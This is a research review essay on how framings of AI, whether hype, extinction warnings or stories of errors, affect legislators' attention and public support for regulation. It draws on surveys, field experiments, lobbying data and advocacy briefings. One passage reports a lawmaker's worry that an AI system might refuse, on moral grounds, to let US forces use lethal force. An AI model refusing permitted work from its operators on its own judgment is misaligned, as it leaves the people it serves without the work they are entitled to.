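Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did no formal statistical testing, so we don't know whether the people who expected AGI soonest also wanted the strictest limits. They also recruited participants through professional networks, with money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. People who already worried about AI were probably more likely to accept the invitation.

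For Congress itself, the nearest substitute is an analysis of members' public statements. In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to search for what every member had said about AI and another to score the results. About 20 members, from both parties, appeared to take AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotes from 151 members.

Among the 21 members on the published list, belief in AGI reveals little about what a politician wants. Seven of them, six Republicans and one Democrat, talked mainly about beating China. Most of the others spoke of dangers to people. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, compared humans' prospects with those of the Neanderthals. The author says the scores are noisy. For example, the Democrat in the China group, Senator Elissa Slotkin, introduced a bill two months later to restrict military uses of AI. A politician can want to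 beat China and still want some rules for AI. Silence is also hard to interpret, since a member may have a view on AGI but no reason to announce it.

In February 2026, Baroness Berger asked the UK government in the House of Lords when it expected superintelligence. Lord Leong replied for the government that there was "considerable debate" and that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). He was reporting other people's forecasts and may not have believed any of them.

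### How AI became a partisan issue

Republicans and Democrats in the American states at first agreed on much of AI policy. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combine a survey of state legislators with a study of four early laws to explain why that agreement weakened. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

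Among those who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% chose the one calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one saying they would not be too difficult to address. The parties differed more on specific questions. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, though the parties were close on self-driving cars, at 28% and 31%.

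In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Its supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, but met resistance from legislators who denied that the bias existed. The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, saying that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept a requirement to open its documents to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

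Illinois moved in the other direction. Both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report the race of the applicants they interviewed and hired, although the amendment carried no penalties.

In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms set insurance associations against civil rights and consumer groups. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A 2022 bill restricting the use of facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes. Six academics testified, all in favour, and only two witnesses opposed the bill.

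Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI becomes partisan when legislators tie it to an existing dispute between the parties, such as racial justice or the size of government. The factors they identify are how sponsors define the problem, what the law would require, who testifies, and which existing policy field the bill falls into. Sponsors can often choose the field. The Colorado facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so the debate was not only about policing.

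The explanation is plausible, but four laws are too few to show which of these factors matters most. The academics may have persuaded Colorado's Republicans in 2022, or Republicans may have distrusted government cameras more than they distrusted insurers. All four bills became law, so the study leaves out any that failed because of partisanship. Early agreement may also have been shallow, with some Republicans accepting weak rules to prevent strong ones and Democrats accepting the same rules as a first step.

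By 2026 the parties' positions depended heavily on the subject. Chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners worried legislators almost everywhere. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts new laws on these or similar chatbots that year in eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Republicans disagreed among themselves about who should regulate AI. The White House wanted preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The Ohio Republicans preferred state rules to federal ones, and 77% of the Republican women among the congressional aides wanted a mixture of the two.

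Members of the same party can also have different fears about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House discussion in April. A Virginia Republican worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let US forces use lethal force, and a South Carolina Republican asked whether it should be illegal to use someone's likeness in AI pornography. The first concern is a reason to want AI that obeys the military more readily, and the second is a reason to create a new offence.

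### Where the beliefs come from

#### Staff, lobbyists and chatbots

Legislators learn about most technical subjects from their staff, and few staff know much about AI. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who advised Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024, analysed AI bills for him and met companies, constituents and agencies. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) calls Congress "hungry for technical expertise". The fellowship programme that sent her there had 36 congressional fellows to fill about 90 openings.

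An office without such an adviser depends more on whoever asks for a meeting, and companies have the money to ask often. Income from AI-related lobbying reached a record in the last quarter of 2025, led by large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *The AI Industry Boom* (2026). Some of the security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues feared the consequences, describing a government that could not test the systems it bought and struggled to tell sales talk from fact.

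Policymakers now also use AI itself as a source. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, a consultancy. In 2026, 27% said that AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. That put AI level with experts and web searches. The figure covers all topics, but some policymakers and staff may now be using chatbots for advice on how to regulate the companies that make them.

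#### Advocates and researchers

Advocacy groups compete for the same meetings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* explains that ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, briefs British lawmakers and gives citizens tools for writing to them. By December 2025 more than 100 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies had backed its campaign. But its founder, Andrea Miotti, said most lawmakers had not heard about superintelligence, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. The group has since drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports.

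The signatures show that some lawmakers will publicly support this view. They are weaker evidence that the briefings changed anyone's mind, because lawmakers who already worry about AI are more likely to agree to a meeting.

A similar doubt applies to researchers, whose disagreements reach lawmakers as conflicting testimony. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the research may make people more concerned, but people who are already frightened also have more reason to read it. The same question arises in Congress, where Bill Foster, who studied physics, Ted Lieu, who studied computer science, and Don Beyer, who has studied machine learning, are among the members most concerned about AI safety.

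#### The press

Critics often blame journalists for AI hype. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) checked this using the 208 articles about AI that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded each article for 40 features, including whether benefits or costs dominated, whether the article made grand claims, and whom it quoted.

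AI's benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and its drawbacks in 37%. Most articles neither made grand promises about AI nor said it had fallen short of earlier ones, but saying it had fallen short was more common. More than half mentioned technical shortcomings. Only five mentioned mass job losses, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared. A legislator who relied on these articles would have thought of AI as a useful but somewhat flawed product.

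The tone varied greatly with the people quoted.

| People quoted in the article | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product discussed | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

An article's subject influences both its tone and its sources, so it is hard to tell whether consulting an independent expert makes a journalist more critical. A report on a product launch naturally quotes the developer, while a report on a wrongful arrest may not. Vicsek and colleagues found that journalists could also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, drawbacks still dominated in 38% of those in *The New York Times*, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

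The study ends five months before ChatGPT's release, after which coverage of AI rose sharply, so it cannot show whether the press is cautious now. It also counts only hopeful claims as hype, so it would miss exaggerated warnings.

#### Stories about AI

Lawmakers also interpret new events through stories they already know. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, a 2026 essay in the *Washington University Journal of Law & Policy*, the legal scholar Claire Boine argues that such stories can determine policy. She begins with the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol, and in May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

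The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked the United States into a space race. American writers and officials took up the comparison and began to describe a new cold war. In a contest like that, one side's gain is the other's loss, so export controls seem natural and cooperation on safety naive. Boine points out that the Chinese plan did not mention the United States, and that Canada had published its own national strategy a few months earlier.

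Her essay explains well why a particular policy felt reasonable to the people who adopted it, but it is less convincing about what caused the policy. The evidence that Go influenced China's plan is mostly the plan's timing and Lee's opinion, and a national strategy of that size was probably under way before Ke Jie played. American officials also had reasons to worry about China that were unrelated to Sputnik, such as US dependence on chips made in Taiwan.

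Boine's second example is the European Union's AI Act. Officials drafted it after a series of scandals over biased algorithms, and when ChatGPT appeared, they sought advice from researchers who feared much more powerful systems. The law therefore combines two ideas of what AI is, and it can miss a product that fits neither, such as a companion chatbot that harms a teenager. The people lawmakers consult can thus affect which dangers a law covers.

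### Do warnings serve the people who give them?

When the head of an AI company warns that AI could be catastrophic, many listeners suspect a commercial motive. They accuse the company of seeking publicity, because the warning implies that its product is very powerful, or of seeking rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

There is some evidence for both. Sam Altman's proposal to license only future models is consistent with either. Alarm has also brought the technology industry public money. A commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, warned in 2021 that America was unprepared for AI and recommended large federal investment in chip production. Congress approved $52 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturers the following year. In Boine's account, fear of China led to the subsidies, and chipmakers gained more directly than AI companies.

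The evidence on the other side includes people who lost or risked money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later said it would not take them back. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed a letter warning that AI might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, the work the signatories are paid to do. Boine adds that OpenAI's founders set out to build AGI and that most early employees joined because they believed in that goal, when few people thought it achievable.

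Companies have also lobbied against rules. OpenAI opposed California's 2024 safety bill, and the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* says that large technology companies sought the broadest possible preemption of state AI laws. The institute is not neutral, since it favours state regulation, but Bloomberg Government also found that preemption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025.

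This lobbying is evidence against only the accusation that companies want rules to burden their rivals. A company with that aim would usually support strict rules, so opposing a bill suggests that it had no such plan, at least for that bill. The lobbying is consistent with critics' claim that companies issue warnings purely for publicity, since such a company would talk about danger in interviews and still resist any law that followed. Support for preemption is also ambiguous, because a large company might want a single weak federal law or a single strict one.

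#### What a motive can tell a lawmaker

A self-serving warning can still be true, but the motive affects how much a lawmaker can learn from it, and probability theory shows how. Let $D$ mean that the danger is real and $W$ that a particular speaker warns of it. After hearing the warning, the odds that the danger is real are

$$\frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(\text{not } D \mid W)} = \frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(W \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}.$$

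If a lawmaker starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the odds are 1 to 9. A warning from a company that profits from warnings, and would issue one with 90% probability whether or not the danger existed, should neither raise nor lower that 10%. But suppose the warning comes from an employee who loses money by speaking out, and who would do so with 60% probability if the danger were real and 10% if it were not. The odds then become 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. These numbers are invented, and an employee who gives up a fortune may be sincere but mistaken, which would raise the 10% probability of a warning when there is no danger.

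The same calculation applies to people who say the risk is small. A company that wants to avoid liability will tend to call its product safe whether or not it is, so its reassurance should not change the lawmaker's mind either. In Colorado, ten insurance associations opposed the bill on biased pricing or asked for large exemptions. Their members would have had to test their own algorithms and report the results. Governments competing for investment have a reason to play down danger. Sceptical authors, like alarmed ones, have books to sell. Employees whose shares would lose value under strict rules have a reason to say nothing.

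Idaho's law on pretrial software shows that legislators can get useful information from a witness with a financial interest in a bill. One of the bill's strongest supporters was the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail. Those companies lose business when a judge releases someone without bail, and the software threatened to make such releases more common. The coalition's director argued that trade secrecy prevented defendants from seeing how the software assessed them, a claim legislators could check. An association of defence lawyers opposed the bill, arguing that the existing bail system was a proven injustice, while bias in the software was only theoretical. Both arguments were useful to legislators, but neither group's motives could settle which problem was worse.

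A claim about what AI will be able to do in five years is harder to check than a trade secret, but lawmakers can at least look at how accurate the speaker's earlier forecasts were. In Todd's comparison, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than the general public's, even though most of the public had nothing to sell.

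## Does the way AI is presented change what lawmakers do?

Sending a state legislator's office a story or a fact sheet about AI makes the office more likely to click on a link or sign up for a webinar. Nobody has yet shown that a story or a fact sheet changes a vote on an AI bill. No researcher seems to have told some officeholders that AI is nearly superintelligent and others that it is error-prone, then compared how the two groups acted.

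### Emails to every state legislator

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran a field experiment on more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned the offices to different treatments during their ordinary work and recorded how the offices responded, so the results do not depend on which lawmakers agree to meet an advocate. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan in advance so that they could not later pick whichever comparison looked best.

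In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to send each office one of six emails. Every email included an invitation to a webinar for state legislators that December. Some offices received a narrative, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams or the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Others received expert information, consisting of neutral facts and a fact sheet. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email had two versions, one about AI's ethical and social effects and one about the economy and international competition. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links, who registered for the webinar and who attended.

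Offices that received a narrative engaged 34% more than the control group, and offices that received expert information engaged 28% more. The difference is too small to show that narratives work better than expert information, and Schiff and Schiff conclude only that they worked just as well. In an account for a general audience, the researchers say this surprised them because governments put so much effort into acquiring technical expertise on AI.

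Both figures are relative to the control group, and the abstract omits the control group's own rate and the absolute differences. Without them, nobody can tell how many extra offices the messages reached. If 3% of the control group had engaged, an increase of 34% would bring the figure to about 4%, or one more office for every hundred emails. If 30% had engaged, the same increase would mean ten more. (Both rates are invented.)

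Schiff and Schiff found that the ethical and economic versions attracted equal engagement in both parties. Advocates are therefore probably wrong to assume that Republicans will read only about China, or Democrats only about discrimination, at least about what they will open.

These two versions are also the closest the experiment came to testing the dispute over AI hype. Williams went to jail because a system made a mistake, while a race with China makes sense only if AI is powerful. But the stories differ in many other ways, such as their subject (policing or national rivalry) and whether they have a named victim, so their equal appeal is weak evidence of how legislators would respond to claims about AI's abilities.

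Legislative offices responded more to both stories and facts in states with more professional legislatures, which have more staff, better pay and longer sessions, and in states with little earlier experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff could not assign these traits at random, so other differences between the states may explain the pattern. More professional legislatures may have responded more simply because they have staff to read the email, in which case many of the clicks came from aides. The state legislatures that meet for only a month a year have the least access to information about AI, and an email is least likely to help them.

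### From a click to a vote

Clicking on a story carries almost no risk for a legislator, whereas supporting a bill can anger voters or donors. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments, on subjects other than AI, that measured legislators' public support. In one, a disabled veteran who campaigned on the issue briefed some legislators in a southern state on bills to help veterans, and a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave others the same information. Each briefing covered four bills chosen at random from sixteen. The researchers measured support by recording which bills each legislator cosponsored.

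The campaigner's briefings had no detectable effect, although he knew the legislature well and met 22 of his 24 legislators. The staffer's briefings raised support by about four percentage points. The raw difference was more than ten points, but part of it arose because the staffer had, by chance, received a different mix of bills.

The other three experiments each covered about 200 legislators in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges sent emails asking for tweets in favour of education funding. Sending a research report with the request made no measurable difference. In the last experiment, the control group received no email, and no legislator in either group tweeted.

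Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. That is plausible, but the comparison involved only one staffer and one campaigner, and the staffer may have been more persuasive. The think tank was also an outsider, so if Camp and colleagues are right, the AI emails may have changed few positions. However, the think tank was not asking for support for a particular bill.

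Legislators also differ over which outsiders they want to hear from about AI. In a survey that followed their email experiment, Jacobson and colleagues asked 129 offices to rank seven types of source by how important it was to listen to them. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, but on ethical and social questions, both parties on average put academics second. A forecast of superintelligence might therefore carry more weight with a Republican if it came from a company, while one from a professor could carry weight with both parties. These rankings reflect only what legislators said they would do, and Jacobson and colleagues did not test them by varying the source.

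A good story can even reduce support for a bill. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. The story of Robert Williams might likewise get a legislator to click but make them less willing to support a facial recognition bill, by turning the bill into another partisan argument about race and policing.

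Presentation may also affect which kind of rule officials prefer. *The effect of psychological bias on public officials' attitudes* reports two survey experiments on 1,024 Chinese officials, which compared the answers of randomly chosen groups shown different texts. When the text presented risks in negative terms, the officials were more reluctant to use indirect policy tools, where the government usually works through others, than direct ones, where it usually acts itself. The effect grew when the researchers prompted them to think about the public interest. If the same happened with AI, a frightening briefing might make officials prefer a government licence to a scheme that relies on insurers or industry standards. But the experiments were not about AI, and Chinese officials work under very different pressures from elected legislators.

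### Does Congress follow the public?

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined whether the attention members of Congress give to AI follows the public's. Schiff found 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from January 2017 to December 2019, and compared them with about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 5,773 articles from *The New York Times*. He then used keyword lists to find messages about innovation, ethics or international competition, and a message could count in more than one category.

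Interest in AI was growing everywhere, so the public's and Congress's tweets about it would have risen together even if neither group had read the other's. To account for this, Schiff's main models estimate Congress's weekly count from its own recent past. Schiff then tests whether the ups and downs left unexplained match those in the public's count for the same week.

The table shows how common each frame was. Its last column gives the estimated rise in congressional tweets in a week when public tweets of the same kind rose by one standard deviation, roughly a typical swing.

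| Subject | Share of public AI tweets | Share of congressional AI tweets | Rise in congressional tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 20% |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 13% (not significant) |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 4% (not significant) |

For AI as a whole, the 22% increase is about one and a half extra tweets a week from the entire Congress, on top of the usual six or seven. Influence in the other direction was much weaker, with the public's tweets about AI rising by only 2% when Congress tweeted more about it.

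A same-week match cannot show whose attention changed first, so Schiff also modelled Congress, the public and the newspaper together, testing whether attention from one in the previous two weeks helped to predict another's current attention. The results were similar. Public attention predicted congressional attention to AI in general and to innovation, but not to ethics or competition, and accounted for about 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's AI tweets overall.

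Schiff concludes that the public had no special role in drawing Congress's attention to AI's ethics. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because a result that falls short of statistical significance is not the same as no effect. The estimate for ethics was 0.26 extra tweets a week, against 0.46 for innovation. Working back from the reported p-values, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.18 or 0.19. If the errors are independent, the difference between the estimates is

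$$0.46 - 0.26 = 0.20, \quad \text{with a standard error of } \sqrt{0.18^2 + 0.19^2} \approx 0.26.$$

A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the same-week data don't rule out that Congress responds to the public almost as much on ethics as on innovation.

Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethical issues rose from almost nothing to about half, overtaking the share that mentioned innovation. The public's share rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%, so something other than the hashtag's users probably drove most of the change in Congress, possibly academics, campaigners or the press. *The New York Times* gave ethics more space over the same period, but its ethics coverage had about the same estimated effect on Congress as the public's tweets did (14%), and neither effect was statistically significant.

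The hashtag's users also represent voters poorly. People who added #AI to a tweet in 2018 probably worked in technology or followed it closely, which may be why so many of them wrote about innovation. A news event can prompt both a voter and a senator to tweet in the same week without either influencing the other, so Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of causation.

Tweets, like clicks, measure attention rather than votes. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so the lawmakers in them had probably never used a chatbot that could draft a speech or invent a court case. AI has since become much more capable and familiar, and either change could make legislators harder to impress with a story.

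### Briefings about extinction

ControlAI's campaign among British politicians comes closest to a real-world trial of the superintelligence message. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Politicians attended all but 14 of them, in person or online, and the rest were with staff only. When the group first showed its campaign statement to some MPs and aides, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but many did.

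*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 politicians had signed by May 2026. Among politicians who met with ControlAI and had not already backed the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which brought in only an estimated five to ten signatures. The evaluation relies partly on ControlAI's own figures and was written by members of a community that works with the group.

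The campaign shows that the word "extinction" does not stop politicians from signing a statement. It is much weaker evidence that the message persuaded them, partly because worried politicians are more likely to accept a meeting. In the statement, signatories also praise specialised AI for improving public services and ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems, so a politician could sign simply to hold ministers to that promise. García Martínez says that after the first 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing their colleagues, so some later signatories may have been following people they trusted. Sexualised deepfakes were also making politicians question whether existing law was adequate, independently of what ControlAI told them.

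Nobody briefed a similar group of politicians about AI's errors, so we can't tell whether that message would have led to more or fewer signatures. Signing also commits a politician to much less than passing a law does. ControlAI's bill against superintelligence went to Parliament as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law.

### The experiment nobody has run

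Even descriptive research on these questions is sparse. *Framing AI Regulation in Congress*, an April 2026 conference paper, begins by noting that little is known about how members of Congress frame AI regulation in their own debates. An experiment on how members respond to other people's frames would have to build on research about other subjects.

Camp and colleagues provide a good model for an experiment on this question. Before a session with multiple AI bills on the agenda, nonpartisan research staff in several state legislatures could brief members in person. The staff would randomly assign some members to hear about AI's greatest successes, such as its proofs of open problems in mathematics, some to hear about its mistakes, such as misread pictures, and some to hear about both. A control group would receive only a summary of the bills. Every statement in the briefings would be true.

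The design would have to compare legislators with one another instead of comparing bills, so it would need many legislators. Camp and colleagues briefed a legislator on four bills and could use the other twelve for comparison. But a legislator who has just heard that AI may soon surpass people will still remember it when the next AI bill comes up.

A rough calculation shows how many. Suppose 10% of legislators cosponsor a typical bill, about the rate for veterans' bills in the southern legislature, and a briefing raises this to 14%, in line with the staffer's effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

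$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.14 \times 0.86)}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}030$$

decisions. If each legislator considers five AI bills, that might seem to require only 206 legislators per group. But someone who supports one AI bill is likelier to support another, so five decisions by one person contain less information than five decisions by different people. With a correlation of 0.2 between them (an assumption), the number of decisions needed grows by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.8$, and each group needs about 370 legislators. Four groups would take nearly 1,500, or a fifth of all the state legislators in the country. Congress, with 535 voting members, is too small.

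The researchers should also record support for different kinds of bill separately. The same belief can lead to more rules or to fewer, so a single question about support for regulation might show no change even if many legislators had changed their positions. Before and after the briefing, the researchers should ask members how capable they think AI is and whether they expect rivals to continue regardless. Otherwise, if the study found no effect, it would be unclear whether members' beliefs had stayed the same or had changed without affecting their positions.

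Legislators talk to one another, and if the control group learned the content of the briefings second-hand, the experiment would understate the effect. It would also be wrong to let members pass a law after hearing only half the evidence, so everyone should receive the full briefing before the final vote. The experiment could then measure cosponsorship and amendments, but not the final vote.

A cheaper version could study the managers who buy AI for public agencies. Researchers would give them all the same test results for a system that reads benefit claims, but describe it to some as a breakthrough and to others as a tool with known faults. They would then ask how many claims a caseworker should check by hand. The answers would show whether the description alone can change how much checking managers ask for, though managers might choose differently when they face a real budget and backlog.

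## Does the way AI is presented change public support for regulation?

The way AI is presented changes public support for regulating it, but usually only slightly. In survey experiments, people who read about AI's dangers become a little more supportive of rules, while those who read about its benefits rarely become much less supportive. Presentation changes people's beliefs about AI much more than their views on what the government should do about it.

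### Do catastrophe headlines distract people?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how risks are debated in public, cites the editors as an example of critics who want to set aside the question of extinction. The editors relied on the distraction hypothesis, which O'Shaughnessy had applied to officials with limited time.

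*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the hypothesis that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms into steps that each need evidence. That talk would first have to cause some change, such as more hype and investment, and the change would then have to take attention away from present harms. The first step is doubtful for investment. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the increase, and the rush to build AI then gave more people a reason to worry about extinction.

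*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. The researchers ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

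The catastrophe headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
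| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted for the chance that a few would look significant by luck. After the adjustment, only the +0.18 is clearly significant. It means that reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms too, which is the opposite of distraction. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* had raised this possibility, arguing that attention to one harm from a technology can draw attention to its other harms.

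The −0.42 is the only result that favours the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly misses significance (adjusted p = 0.051). It also failed to recur in the third experiment. Working back from the unadjusted p-values, each of the two impact estimates has a standard error of about 0.15, so their average is

$$\frac{-0.42 + 0.11}{2} \approx -0.16, \quad \text{with a standard error of } \frac{\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.15^2}}{2} \approx 0.11.$$

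The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of almost 0.4 points to a very slight rise. Even a fall of 0.4 points would be small on a ten-point scale. The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps because each participant in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen harm, while those in the third rated all the harms. The second experiment also included British participants and the third did not.

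In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. The qualifier is apt because a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a legislative committee that uses its only hearing of the month to discuss extinction has no time left for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in agenda-setting, funding or regulators' attention. O'Shaughnessy's version of the hypothesis remains untested.

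### From worry to support for rules

Someone can worry about AI without wanting a law, so experiments that ask about policy are more useful to a legislator than those that ask only about worry. In an American survey experiment from May 2024, about 3,000 people first read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Others read a parallel article about how AI would make them worse, and a control group read no article.

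On a seven-point scale, the article about AI's risks lowered people's expectations of its effects on daily life by 0.80 points, and the article about its benefits raised them by 0.40. The articles had far less effect on how important people considered federal regulation. The article about risks raised that rating by 0.21 points, and the article about benefits did not significantly reduce it.

The length of the text probably matters, and a single sentence seems to change support very little. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested one-sentence frames, some with pictures. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no frame, 59% among those who read that AI could improve lives, and 55% among those who read that it could end humanity.

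#### An experiment on AI and the environment

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans about AI and the environment. Some participants read that AI saves energy, particularly in buildings, and others read that it consumes as much electricity as whole countries. Half of these messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist, but the source made almost no difference. The table shows the changes compared with a control group, on scales from −100 to 100.

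| Outcome | After positive message | After negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Support for regulation moved about a fifth as far as belief, in both directions, and the evidence that it moved at all is fairly weak. Brodeur and colleagues' abstract lists lower support for regulation as an effect of positive messages, but that result misses the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.069). They also used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction, so significance is easier to reach. This is legitimate because they registered their predictions in advance, but on the more common two-sided test, the p-value for the negative message would double from 0.027 to 0.054, just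 missing the threshold too.

Support for subsidies shifted much more after the positive message, probably because both the message and the subsidy concerned energy use in buildings. People seem to apply what they have just read to the policy that matches it most closely. If so, a story about a wrongful arrest might increase public support for a rule on face recognition without changing opinion on licences for frontier models.

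A common explanation for the power of frightening messages is negativity bias, the tendency of bad news to affect people more than good news. *The guarded engagement loop* applies this to AI, arguing that even modest negativity in the press can have a disproportionate effect. The experiment from May 2024 fits this well, since the article on risks had the larger effect on every main outcome. The subsidy result and the answers about shopping don't fit. People who read the positive message became more interested in AI-controlled thermostats and fridges, while the negative message had no significant effect on interest in either. Bad news about AI may therefore have more effect than good news on support for restrictions, but less on attitudes to spending.

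### Fear, hope and willingness to act

Campaigners who warn of extinction from AI disagree about whether to frighten people or offer them hope. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Johanna describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article described only the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. A control group read nothing.

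The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. But all three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and the differences between their effects were not statistically significant. If the four groups were equal in size, the experiment would often have missed a difference between two articles smaller than about 0.23 standard deviations, so one tone may still raise support slightly more than another.

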